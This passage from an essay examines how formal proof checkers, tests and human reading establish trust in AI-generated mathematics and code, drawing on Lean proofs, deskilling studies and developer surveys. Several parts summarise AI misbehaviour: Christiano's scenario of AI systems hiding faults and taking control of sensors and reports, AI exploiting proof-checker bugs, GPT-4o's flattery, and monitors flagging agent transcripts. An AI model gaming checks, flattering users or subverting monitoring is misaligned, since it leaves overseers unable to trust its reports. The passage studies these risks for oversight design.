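When a person wrote the proof, however, somebody who wants to use the theorem under slightly different conditions can usually find someone who knows which assumptions the proof needs. In late November 2026 it was doubtful that anyone knew this for the Riemann proof, except perhaps Alpöge, who had guided Claude for months. The problem is worse for less famous results. Tao describes a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős that has received dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct,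 but no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to judge.

### From a checked proof to an explained one

Understanding can come after the formal check, and sometimes the check helps produce it. The best example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In 2019 the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen proved a theorem they needed to apply algebraic tools to problems about real numbers. Scholze was obsessed with the proof for much of that year, but it required keeping so many things in mind at once that he still had small doubts. In 2020 he asked Lean users to check it.

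Johan Commelin led a team that confirmed the hardest part in about six months and the full theorem in 2022, with only minor corrections. According to slides from the Lean project, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. They could do this because Lean shows what remains to be proved at each point, so a person can work on one step without keeping the others in mind. Commelin found a simpler replacement for one of the heavy tools in the original argument. Scholze said he had learned what made his own proof work, and he called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

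The people in that project wrote the Lean code themselves, so they had to work through the argument. When an AI writes the code, nobody learns by writing it, so people who want to learn from the proof have to read it afterwards.

They started on the Riemann proof at once. An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components and outlines the argument in three steps:

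1. Deep results in number theory show that a certain sum over the primes stays below a limit throughout some stretches of the number line, however far out one looks.
2. Standard analysis shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would be incompatible with that limit.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each such zero with a mirror image on the other side of ½, so there are none on that side either.

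Unlike the checkers' verdict, even this outline shows a number theorist that nearly all the difficulty lies in the first step. Michael Rubinstein has written a draft guide for people who want to study the details. By 22 November, two days after the release, it had 265 pages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) explains that the guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. The guide then reduces the inequality to 13 numbered assumptions but proves none of them outright, so it gave readers plenty of detail without fully proving the hardest part.

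The code has also become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000. At five seconds a line, a person could read the shorter one in under three working weeks, compared with 12 years for the original. That is too fast to learn the number theory, but it is now conceivable that someone could read all of the code. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, published by Plus Maths, describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

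Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. For some theorems, it may never be done. Fifty years after Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, mathematicians are still looking for a proof that explains why. Famous results will at least attract readers, but most of the problems that OpenAI's papers address will never draw a large audience.

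*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) raises a different doubt, about who will do the explaining. Tao had published a "digestion" of a new AI counterexample on his blog, apparently to show how mathematicians could still be useful, and disclosed that an AI had generated the thoughts it reported. Rubinstein also wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems. A person who follows an AI's explanation has still understood something, but Lean has not checked that explanation, which may differ from the Lean proof it describes. Tao also warns that AI prose can be too smooth to learn from. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use those signs to see where to slow down.

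### Making an author explain the result

Some mathematicians want to change what earns credit. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) argues that proofs were always a proxy for understanding, and have become a worse one now that machines can produce proofs without understanding. He proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit that solving an open problem has earned until now. Tao's stricter rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a proof checker has accepted the proof.

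STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying something close to this for its 2027 edition. Each submission needs a video in which one of the authors explains the work. The program committee requires this because, according to its *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a careless author risks some embarrassment. The public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years, though there might have been more without the new rules.

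A video is a sense-check of the author more than of the paper. It should expose an author who can't say what the main idea is, but an author could rehearse a script written by an AI. DeMillo and Lipton propose a harder test for AI companies, which is to pick one result and send a person to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to answer unprepared questions from the audience. Rehearsing for that is much harder, but a conference could hardly arrange it for 1,665 papers before deciding which to accept.

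### Whether people lose their skills

People who stop doing or reading a kind of work may also become worse at it. That would weaken any arrangement that relies on them to step in when the formal criterion fails.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and their doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the three months before the system was introduced with the three months after.

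| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

After the introduction of AI, the doctors' detection rate when working without it was 6.0 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn.

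But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in periods of the same length, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The last row of the table also suggests that something else had changed. In most trials AI raises the adenoma detection rate, yet here the rate was lower with AI than it had been without it a few months earlier. That difference is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, a heavier workload or healthier patients could account for part of the fall that looks like lost skill. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the marks on the screen, a habit they could presumably break.

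For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) of Anthropic recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know a library called Trio. The programmers had to write two small features with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group finished the coding only about two minutes sooner on average, partly because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, and that difference could easily be chance.

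Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than the Polish study, but with so few people the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. Participants took the quiz right after the task, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up over the following weeks. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, whereas current agents do the whole job, which probably leaves the user even less to learn from.

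How the participants used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. Those who handed over the coding or the debugging averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more, about the same as people without AI. Two people in this higher-scoring group let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these approaches, so keener or more able programmers may have chosen to ask better questions. Still, this is the closest either study comes to comparing people who read AI work with people who don't, and it suggests that programmers can let an AI write the code and still learn by reading it.

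Losing a skill isn't always serious. Few people can extract a square root by hand, but calculators are reliable enough that this doesn't matter. Proof checkers may likewise make it unnecessary to know how to check a proof line by line. Losing the ability to find errors in unfamiliar code would be more serious for a software team, because the team needs that skill to repair faults its tests miss.

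### Whether anyone would notice a wrong criterion

People also use what they understand to decide what to ask for. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that nobody can draw a line between the answers they want from mathematicians and the explanations they could do without. People who lack a crucial piece of understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they ask the wrong question and get a correct answer to it.

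DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Leonhard Euler, who stated in the eighteenth century that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid picture frame gives 0. Euler's idea of a solid was too loose, and mathematicians argued over proofs and counterexamples for about a century before they arrived at a definition for which the formula holds. If they had only wanted to know whether the formula was true, they would have had less reason to ask what a solid was.

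The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, made a much broader argument of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that some goals are easy to measure. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try out many messages and keep the ones that work. To help Bob work out for himself whether he should vote for Alice, there is no such score. Christiano gives several pairs in which the measurable goal differs from what people really want:

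| What people can measure | What they want |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer reported crimes | Less crime |
| Higher reported satisfaction with life | A good life |
| More wealth on paper | More control over resources |
| Less feeling of uncertainty | More knowledge |

Christiano argues that people have so far pursued the goals in both columns mainly by their own reasoning. Machine learning is a powerful new tool that works by trial and error, so it helps far more with the left column. For a while, the measures would improve along with the things they stand for. Later, the easiest way to reduce reported crime further would be to discourage people from reporting it. By then, AI systems would run so much of the world that few people could follow how it works, and the same optimisation would have shaped the reports that should reveal the problem. Christiano expects well-informed people to disagree about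 whether life is getting better or worse, and to gradually lose the power to change it, without a moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong.

People could fix each problem as it appeared, but they can fix only the problems they notice. Suppose a company's AI has 100 faults and customers would complain about 70 of them. The company trains the AI until nobody complains. If the training fixes those 70, 30 remain. If hiding a fault is easier for the AI than fixing it, more than 30 may remain, and the company sees no complaints in either case. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a world in which people do fix problems as they appear. When an AI system causes harm, they investigate, add the case to its training and improve the monitoring, and the repairs work. But the AI systems eventually take control of the sensors and reports people rely on,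 and everything continues to look fine.

Christiano says the story assumes a harder technical problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expects. He meant it to show that sensible repairs could fail, and it isn't evidence that they usually will.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) objected that people have always employed agents who know more than they do. Most clients can't judge their lawyer's arguments or their surgeon's technique, and they lose something as a result, but competition and reputation keep the loss tolerable. Hanson saw nothing in the economic research on such relationships to suggest that smarter agents bring disaster. Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined that research in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and found that economists have rarely studied agents far more capable than their employers.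 The research therefore supports neither side very strongly. Human experts also check each other's work, which would help less if every available expert were an AI trained on the same measure.

People can also notice a bad result without understanding the system that produced it. The sales staff in the earlier example would notice that the other 39 Smiths were missing the first time they looked for one. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, although users had rated it highly in tests. Both faults are easy to see once someone looks at the output. But Christiano's argument is about results that take years to appear or that only a specialist could recognise, and the GPT-4o case gives little reason to think people would notice those.

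The prediction is also hard to test, because it implies that the measures will look good, so good measures can't count against it. Some evidence comes from how people discovered that particular criteria were wrong. Engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading the problems one at a time, about a year and a half after other developers had screened them. Another Lean user pointed out that the supposedly open problem Gemini had "solved" was not open.

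In other cases AI noticed the problem. AI models wrote extra tests that exposed the gap in the tests for Django's password handling, and an AI agent found a security hole in code that a project's maintainers had already accepted. So bad criteria can still be noticed when people read less, provided somebody asks an AI to look for them. But somebody still has to decide whether what the AI finds is a real fault, which requires knowing what the software is for.

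## How does the shift change what people trust, and how much?

Trust here means willingness to rely on work that one hasn't checked. A programmer who uses a function without reading it needs much more trust in whoever wrote it than one who reads every line first. As formal criteria replace reading, people rely on more work they haven't seen, and they depend on different people and programs being trustworthy.

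In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people come to rely on machines. They call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it by relying on it where it fails, while those who trust it too little disuse it by turning down useful help.

It was easy to trust the AI mathematics of autumn 2026 too much or too little. OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture came with Lean code, but the code proved something else, so a reader who took the conjecture as proved because of the code trusted too much. On 22 November the astrophysicist Angela Collier joked that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 250,000 pages, "so you cannot check it". Anyone who took this literally would trust too little. As sunshowers (2026) replied in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, anyone can download the Lean code and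 check it, many people have, and the check doesn't use the pages.

Trust can also be right on average but wrong in most particular cases. Suppose an AI writes good code for 95% of routine functions and 40% of functions that handle unusual data, and nine in ten of the functions it writes are routine. About 90% of its functions will be good. A manager who expects that rate from every function will be right on average, but will trust the routine functions slightly too little and the unusual ones far too much.

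### Whom a pass asks people to trust

Someone who reads the work trusts their own judgement. Someone who accepts a pass trusts the author of the criterion, the program that applies it and the people who maintain both. For the customer-sorting function, the change looks like this:

| How the company accepts the function | Whom or what it trusts | How that trust could be misplaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
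| An employee reads the code | The employee's knowledge and attention | The employee skims the line that overwrites a Smith |
| The code passes the test suite | Whoever chose the tests, and the program that runs them | No test contains two customers with the same surname |
| The code has a formal proof | Whoever wrote the formal statement, and the developers of the proof checker | The statement requires the list to be in order but not to be complete |

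A criterion also concentrates trust in fewer people. If ten employees each read 100 functions, one careless reader affects only 100 of them, but if the author of the tests forgets about repeated surnames, all 1,000 functions go without that check. On the other hand, one author can spend a week on a test suite that will check thousands of functions, while nobody can spend a week on each function.

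*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues for making this shift deliberately. Its author, responding to an OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture, admits to not understanding the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. The essay argues that expert review won't keep up by itself as AI arguments become harder for experts to follow. With formal proofs, people would only have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

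Checking the definitions behind a formal proof is a much smaller job than checking the proof itself, but few people can do it for an advanced theorem, and everybody else has to trust them. Sometimes there may be nobody to trust, since Kevin Buzzard had met no one who claimed to have carefully checked the 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups.

### Is believing a Lean result an appeal to authority?

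Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), published on the site Proofs and Prompts, he objects that people treated OpenAI's 722 papers as solutions on the day they came out, before mathematicians had time to study them. He doesn't claim to know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

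On this view, mathematicians learn by being sceptical. Friedman borrows the mathematician David Bessis's example that a straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a third crossing, and will see why the claim is true when they fail. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives way only when compelled to. Lean automates the sceptic's part, so a person who reads only its verdict misses the dialogue.

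Anyone can rerun a Lean proof instead of taking an authority's word for it, but sunshowers lists what that person still has to believe. The logic must be sound, meaning that it yields only truths if its axioms are true, and the checking program must apply that logic correctly. No checker can verify itself, so people always have to trust some part of it. They also have to check that the code compiles and proves the right theorem.

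Rerunning the check therefore removes the need to trust OpenAI, or whoever else supplied the proof, but most mathematicians must still trust logicians and Lean's developers, since few have studied either the logic or the kernel. Friedman is right about this remaining trust. But it rests on the same short list of beliefs for every theorem, so many people have a reason to look for mistakes in it. Anyone who finds one can demonstrate it, whereas an ordinary appeal to authority offers no such way to settle a disagreement. When Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture to a short proof of `False`, nobody had to weigh his reputation against that of Lean's developers.

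Being personally convinced doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct either. Andrew Wiles was convinced by his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had a gap. Friedman's standard suits a mathematician who wants to understand a result, but it is risky for someone who only wants to avoid relying on a false theorem.

How many people can rerun a check depends on its size. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had a single command that rechecks a whole project inside a sandbox, and a stricter mode that also uses all four extra checkers. Several checkers could handle the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. But a project on the General Courtade–Kumar theorem already has more than 50 million lines, and Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura wrote in October that the present method of using external checkers doesn't scale to such sizes. Until it does, most people who rely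 on those proofs will have to trust someone else's report that the check ran.

### The proof that exhausted its referees

Formal checking can also lead people to trust a result that expert readers were unable to vouch for. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, the share filled by the usual pyramid of cannonballs. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations, and a journal asked twelve referees to review it.

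The referees had reason to be careful, because mathematicians had found errors in an earlier published proof by Wu-Yi Hsiang. According to Cambridge University Press, they checked many parts closely and found no mistakes, but didn't have the time or energy to verify everything. In 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the review continued until they "became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared nearly eight years after he submitted it, without the referees' complete certification.

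Hales had meanwhile started a project to prove the theorem formally and so bypass the referees. His team finished in 2014. The formal statement, which Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, set out, concerns balls of radius 1. For every packing there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, the number *N* of ball centres within distance *r* of a fixed point satisfies

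*N* ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*².

A reader can confirm with school mathematics that this is Kepler's claim. Each ball has volume 4π/3, and a spherical container of radius *r* has volume 4π*r*³/3. Apart from balls that stick out at the edge, the share of the container they fill is therefore *N*/*r*³, which is at most

π/√18 + *c*/*r*.

As the container grows, *c*/*r* shrinks towards zero and leaves 74%.

The rest of the check is mostly computer time. The main part took about five hours on an ordinary processor of the period. Two of the three supporting calculations took less than a day each, and the third took about 5,000 hours, or seven months on a single processor. At least three groups have run all of it, including an anonymous referee, who was able to finish checking, unlike the first twelve referees.

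The formal proof showed that the referees had been right to believe the theorem without certifying the original proof. While formalizing it, Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors, and a larger one in the most technical part of the original argument. They also rewrote the proof so thoroughly that the formal version doesn't show whether the original has other mistakes.

The formal proof still requires some trust in people. The team proved one part in the proof checker Isabelle and everything else in another, HOL Light, so somebody had to copy a statement from one language to the other by hand. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project. But the copying involves no new mathematics, and anyone trained in both systems can compare the two versions. People who believe the theorem now rely on a short statement they can read and one translation that they, or someone they hire,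 can inspect, whereas in 2003 they relied on twelve experts' impressions of a proof that none of the experts had fully checked.

### Why people check less when a system is usually right

*Automation complacency* means checking a machine's work less closely because it is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it affects both experts and beginners when other tasks compete with the machine for their attention. A software engineer who has their own code to write and forty AI-written changes to approve is in this situation.

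*Automation bias* is the related habit of following a machine's advice instead of using one's own judgement. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer might see that the sorting function passed its tests and never ask what happens to two customers named Smith. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. The same reviewer might see a correct function fail the outdated test for "de Vries" and tell the AI to change it.

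The doctors in Biro's study who called the AI-drafted replies trustworthy had a point, since 14 of the 18 were sound. But their trust didn't help them find the four faulty drafts, and errors were missed. Because every message came with a draft, the study can't separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of spotting a mistake. Separating the two would require a trial in which some doctors, chosen at random, answered the same messages without AI.

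A similar trial would be needed to find out whether a label such as "tests passed" makes reviewers read less. An experimenter could plant faults that the tests don't cover, show the label to half of the reviewers, and compare how many faults each half finds. The developers in the LeadDev survey who mostly check that AI code runs and passes its tests may have read less because the tests passed, or they may have had no time to read anyway.

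Checking less can be reasonable when bad changes are rare. Suppose a review takes five minutes and a reviewer notices half of the bad changes. Finding one bad change takes 100 minutes on average if one change in ten is bad, but about 167 hours if one in 1,000 is. A sensible team would spend most of those 167 hours on something else.

People who check less also learn less about how reliable the system is. A person who has carefully checked 100 changes and found nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% are bad. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 are bad, they would need about 3,000 clean changes in a row, and more if they sometimes miss a fault. Few people read that much before they start to skim. Even a record that long applies only to the AI model that made the changes and to that kind of task, and companies replace their models every few months.

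People watch a machine less closely when its reliability is constant than when it varies, so steady reliability makes the problem worse. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces several such effects in a computer simulation of human attention, including the more hopeful one that people monitor better if the machine returns the task to them from time to time.

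### What developers report about trust and checking

The largest recent survey of developers' trust is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). It asked how much people trust the output of AI tools at work, and 14,304 of them answered:

| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
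| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" and reports that more than 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. The increase is probably much smaller. In 2025 the survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) put that year's figure at 29%, down from 40%, and ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* reported that 46% distrusted AI's accuracy, up from 31% in 2024. The 2026 survey offered new answers, and the most popular of the four counted as trust is hardly trust at all if the person does go on to verify the output. Without that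 answer, the total falls to 39%, which isn't far above the 2025 figure.

The respondents may have changed too. They choose whether to take part, so they aren't a random sample of developers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* notes that the 2026 survey also stopped asking whether people were developers by profession.

Developers are much more likely to view AI favourably than to rely on it unchecked. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 62% of respondents had a favourable view of using AI, including 71% of daily users, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. That combination makes sense for a tool that saves time on work people can check.

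About 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, but it is harder to establish whether they check them. Only 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to look up the source of an AI answer, a smaller share than the year before, though some presumably check elsewhere. A citation that nobody opens can raise trust without justifying it, as the invented references in the NeurIPS papers did.

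The most direct evidence for code is the LeadDev survey, in which 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But these answers report what people believe happens, and "review" can mean a glance. The surveys therefore suggest that most developers want to verify AI work before relying on it, but don't show how thoroughly they do so.

### What a visible failure does to trust

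When a reader misses a serious error, people have reason to doubt that reader and perhaps some of the reader's past decisions, but a formal check that fails casts doubt on everything it ever accepted. In July 2026, for example, every proof that people had checked only with Lean's official kernel had passed through the same program that accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

In his Xena post, Buzzard says the truth lies between two opposite attitudes to the Lean code that came with OpenAI's papers. Some people might say that the papers must be correct because that is how Lean works. Others might say that a Lean check doesn't mean much, because Lean has had one serious bug and may have more, and an AI will exploit whatever it can.

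One reason not to adopt the second view is that a formal checker is easy to rerun once its developers have fixed it. Con-leche, one of the newer checkers, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so Lean users can quickly find out whether any theorem there depended on a bug. But if a journal discovers that its reviewers never looked up references, somebody has to reread the papers.

The repair doesn't rule out other bugs. Paulson, who had criticised Lean's design, pointed out that people have found bugs of this kind in his own proof checker, Isabelle, and that another could turn up tomorrow. De Moura says that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs.

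How much to trust a proof that passes a formal checker can depend on where the proof came from. Hales and colleagues wrote in 2015 that experts thought the proof checker HOL Light was extremely unlikely to accept a false theorem unless a user deliberately attacked it. A person who writes a proof in good faith would hit a bug only by accident, but an AI that tries thousands of variations until one passes is much more likely to find one, even if nobody intended an attack.

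Visible failures have also pushed people from one kind of check to the other. Hales turned to formal proof because he was frustrated by long delays in refereeing. OpenAI moved the opposite way when its measurements missed GPT-4o's flattery, and promised to let testers' impressions block a launch. Both responses were sensible. But a check keeps its reputation when nobody notices its false passes, which is why developers could go on relying on SWE-bench Verified while many of its tests were faulty.

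## How can formal checks and human reading be combined?

A team that doesn't want to depend on one kind of check can use both. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 pieces of work, of which 600 are good. The tests pass 95% of the good pieces and 30% of the bad ones. A person then reads everything that passed. On average this reader accepts 90% of good work and 40% of bad work. The result depends on which bad pieces the reader accepts:

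| Checks | Good pieces left | Bad pieces left | Share good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Tests only | 570 | 120 | 83% |
| Tests, then a reader whose mistakes are unrelated to the tests' | 513 | 48 | 91% |
| Tests, then a reader who accepts every bad piece the tests accepted | 513 | 120 | 81% |

The reader in the last row is no worse on average. They would still accept 160 of the 400 bad pieces, but those 160 include all 120 that passed the tests. Every bad piece they would reject has already failed the tests. Of the 690 pieces they read, they reject 57, all of them good.

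A second check therefore helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first check's. In this example, the reader rejects 10% of the good pieces, so to be useful they must reject more than 10% of the bad pieces that passed the tests. A team choosing a reader should care less about the person's overall skill than about whether they can spot problems the tests don't detect.

Checks that work in different ways can miss different errors, so combining them can catch more. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested ways of catching wrong numbers in papers written by AI agents. People recomputed a batch of the numbers from the raw files and found 16 errors. An AI auditor and a program that reran the agents' stated calculations each caught most of the 16, but they missed different ones.

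### Reading the specification

People can read the specification and let machines check the work against it. The specification needs only one careful reading, however many pieces of work the machines check. That reading can catch a criterion that tests for the wrong thing, and experts vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in this way. The method fails when the specification omits something and the reader doesn't notice.

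Omissions in a specification are hard to notice just by reading it, so it helps to try it on real work. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, did this for 100 office tasks, such as reformatting a document or filling in a spreadsheet. An AI model drafted a rubric for each task and experts revised it. A coding agent then turned the rubric into a program, which the experts also inspected. Next, the experts scored some AI-made files by hand and compared their marks with the program's, item by item. When the two disagreed, they worked out whether the program had a bug, the rubric was ambiguous, the experts had read it differently, or the file had met the requirement in a valid but unexpected way.

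Even this much care may not have been enough. Zhou and colleagues also paid people to do the tasks, and an expert had to accept each person's file before it counted. When the finished programs scored the best human file for each task, the average was 28 out of 100, and 29% of these files got zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to hard tasks and strict penalties for damage to the file. The expert's acceptance was also a quicker check than the program's. But the experts had compared their marks with the program's only on files made by AI agents, so the programs may also be rejecting sound work that people lay out differently. Scoring some of the human files by hand would show how much this lowered the scores.

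### Reading a random sample

A random sample can reveal kinds of fault that nobody wrote into the specification. If a share *p* of the work is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen pieces are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* = 3/*n*.

This rule gives the earlier bound of about 3% for 100 clean pieces, at 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean pieces. If one of the 300 is faulty, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

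The time it takes to read a sample hardly depends on how much the AI produces. At five minutes each, 300 changes take 25 hours to read, whether they are drawn from 30,000 or three million. But a sample only measures the fault rate. Faults in the unread work remain until someone uses what readers found in the sample to look for them.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the reader notices every fault and that the faults are unrelated, and both assumptions are usually false. The reader in the first example notices only 60% of bad work, so 100 readings that find no faults support an upper bound of 5% on the rate of bad work, and 300 support a bound of 1.7%.

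Related faults can do more damage to the estimate. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied a program that marks answers to maths questions, with eight answers from a small AI model to each question. When the program misread one answer, it tended to misread the others, especially if it had to interpret a fraction or a square root. The correlation was 0.53. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent answers that would carry as much information:

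8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7.

If faults in an AI's work cluster this strongly, a sample of 320 pieces from 40 tasks, eight from each, gives about as much information as 68 independent pieces. Finding no faults would then support an upper bound on the fault rate of about 4%, rather than 1%. Taking one piece from each of 320 tasks would avoid this problem.

People often read too much into small samples that show no errors. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) is unusually candid about the limits of its own. A second check of 40 verdicts in an AI code-review experiment agreed with all 40, but that only limits the rate of disagreement to about 7%, and the experiment needed to rule out errors of around 0.5%. The second checker was also an AI model, so it might have made the same mistakes as the first. In some groups, the sample contained no rejected findings, so it couldn't show whether the original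 scorer had wrongly rejected any. A team that samples only accepted work also can't detect its false rejections.

Auditors can also test whether people understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors choose pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from an AI. If nobody can, the company would pause any release that depends on that work. If 5% of the work would fail such an audit, 45 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 audits give a 99% chance. Some audits would be random, so that trends in the results are meaningful, and the others would target work that looks risky. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no company has tried this yet. The audits would check for a loss of understanding that reading the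 work can miss, since code can be correct even when nobody on the team understands it.

### Reading disputed or high-stakes cases

Random sampling is impractical for finding very rare faults. To show that fewer than one piece of work in a million is dangerous, people would need to read about three million pieces and find nothing. AI companies therefore use automatic monitors to pick out suspicious activity by their own agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50 of them a week. At that rate, reading a random sample of three million would take more than a thousand years.

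By reading the 50, Anthropic learns something about the flagged transcripts, but not about harmful ones that the monitors missed. Reading only the cases where two checks disagree has the same weakness because, as in DeepFact, nobody looks again at a mistake that both checks make.

The remedy that takes the least extra work is to have people also read a small random sample of the cases that the formal checks did not flag. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does this with labels for historical documents. When the AI models agree on a label, the system normally accepts it, but it also sends a random subset of the agreed labels to people to measure how often the models agree on a wrong label.

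Disputes also take time to settle, and many are false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), AI reviewers looked for errors in AI output. Only about 25% of the errors they reported were real when a model reviewed its own output, and 28% when a different model reviewed it. The different models labelled 70% of their real findings major or critical, compared with 55% for models reviewing their own output. But they also gave those labels to 55% of their false alarms, compared with 28%, so a person who read only the findings marked as serious would still spend a lot of time on false alarms.

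Disagreement between an AI and people isn't always the best guide to where a person's opinion is needed. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference. They split each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and looked for the ones where a human score would most improve a prediction of the paper's overall mark. If an AI always scores originality two points too high, the gap is large, but a program can subtract two. A human score adds more where the AI gives nearly every paper the same score but people's scores vary in ways that affect the overall mark. Human scores for three aspects chosen this way predicted the mark almost as well as human scores for all ten, while choosing aspects by disagreement did substantially worse. The test was easy, because an AI model had extracted the "human" scores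 from finished reviews.

A team can also sort changes by risk, as Anthropic's Claude Code team does, and have people review those where a false pass would do the most harm. This fails when a dangerous change gets a low-risk label. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, so appointing competent reviewers is not enough.

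### Keeping some tests hidden from the AI

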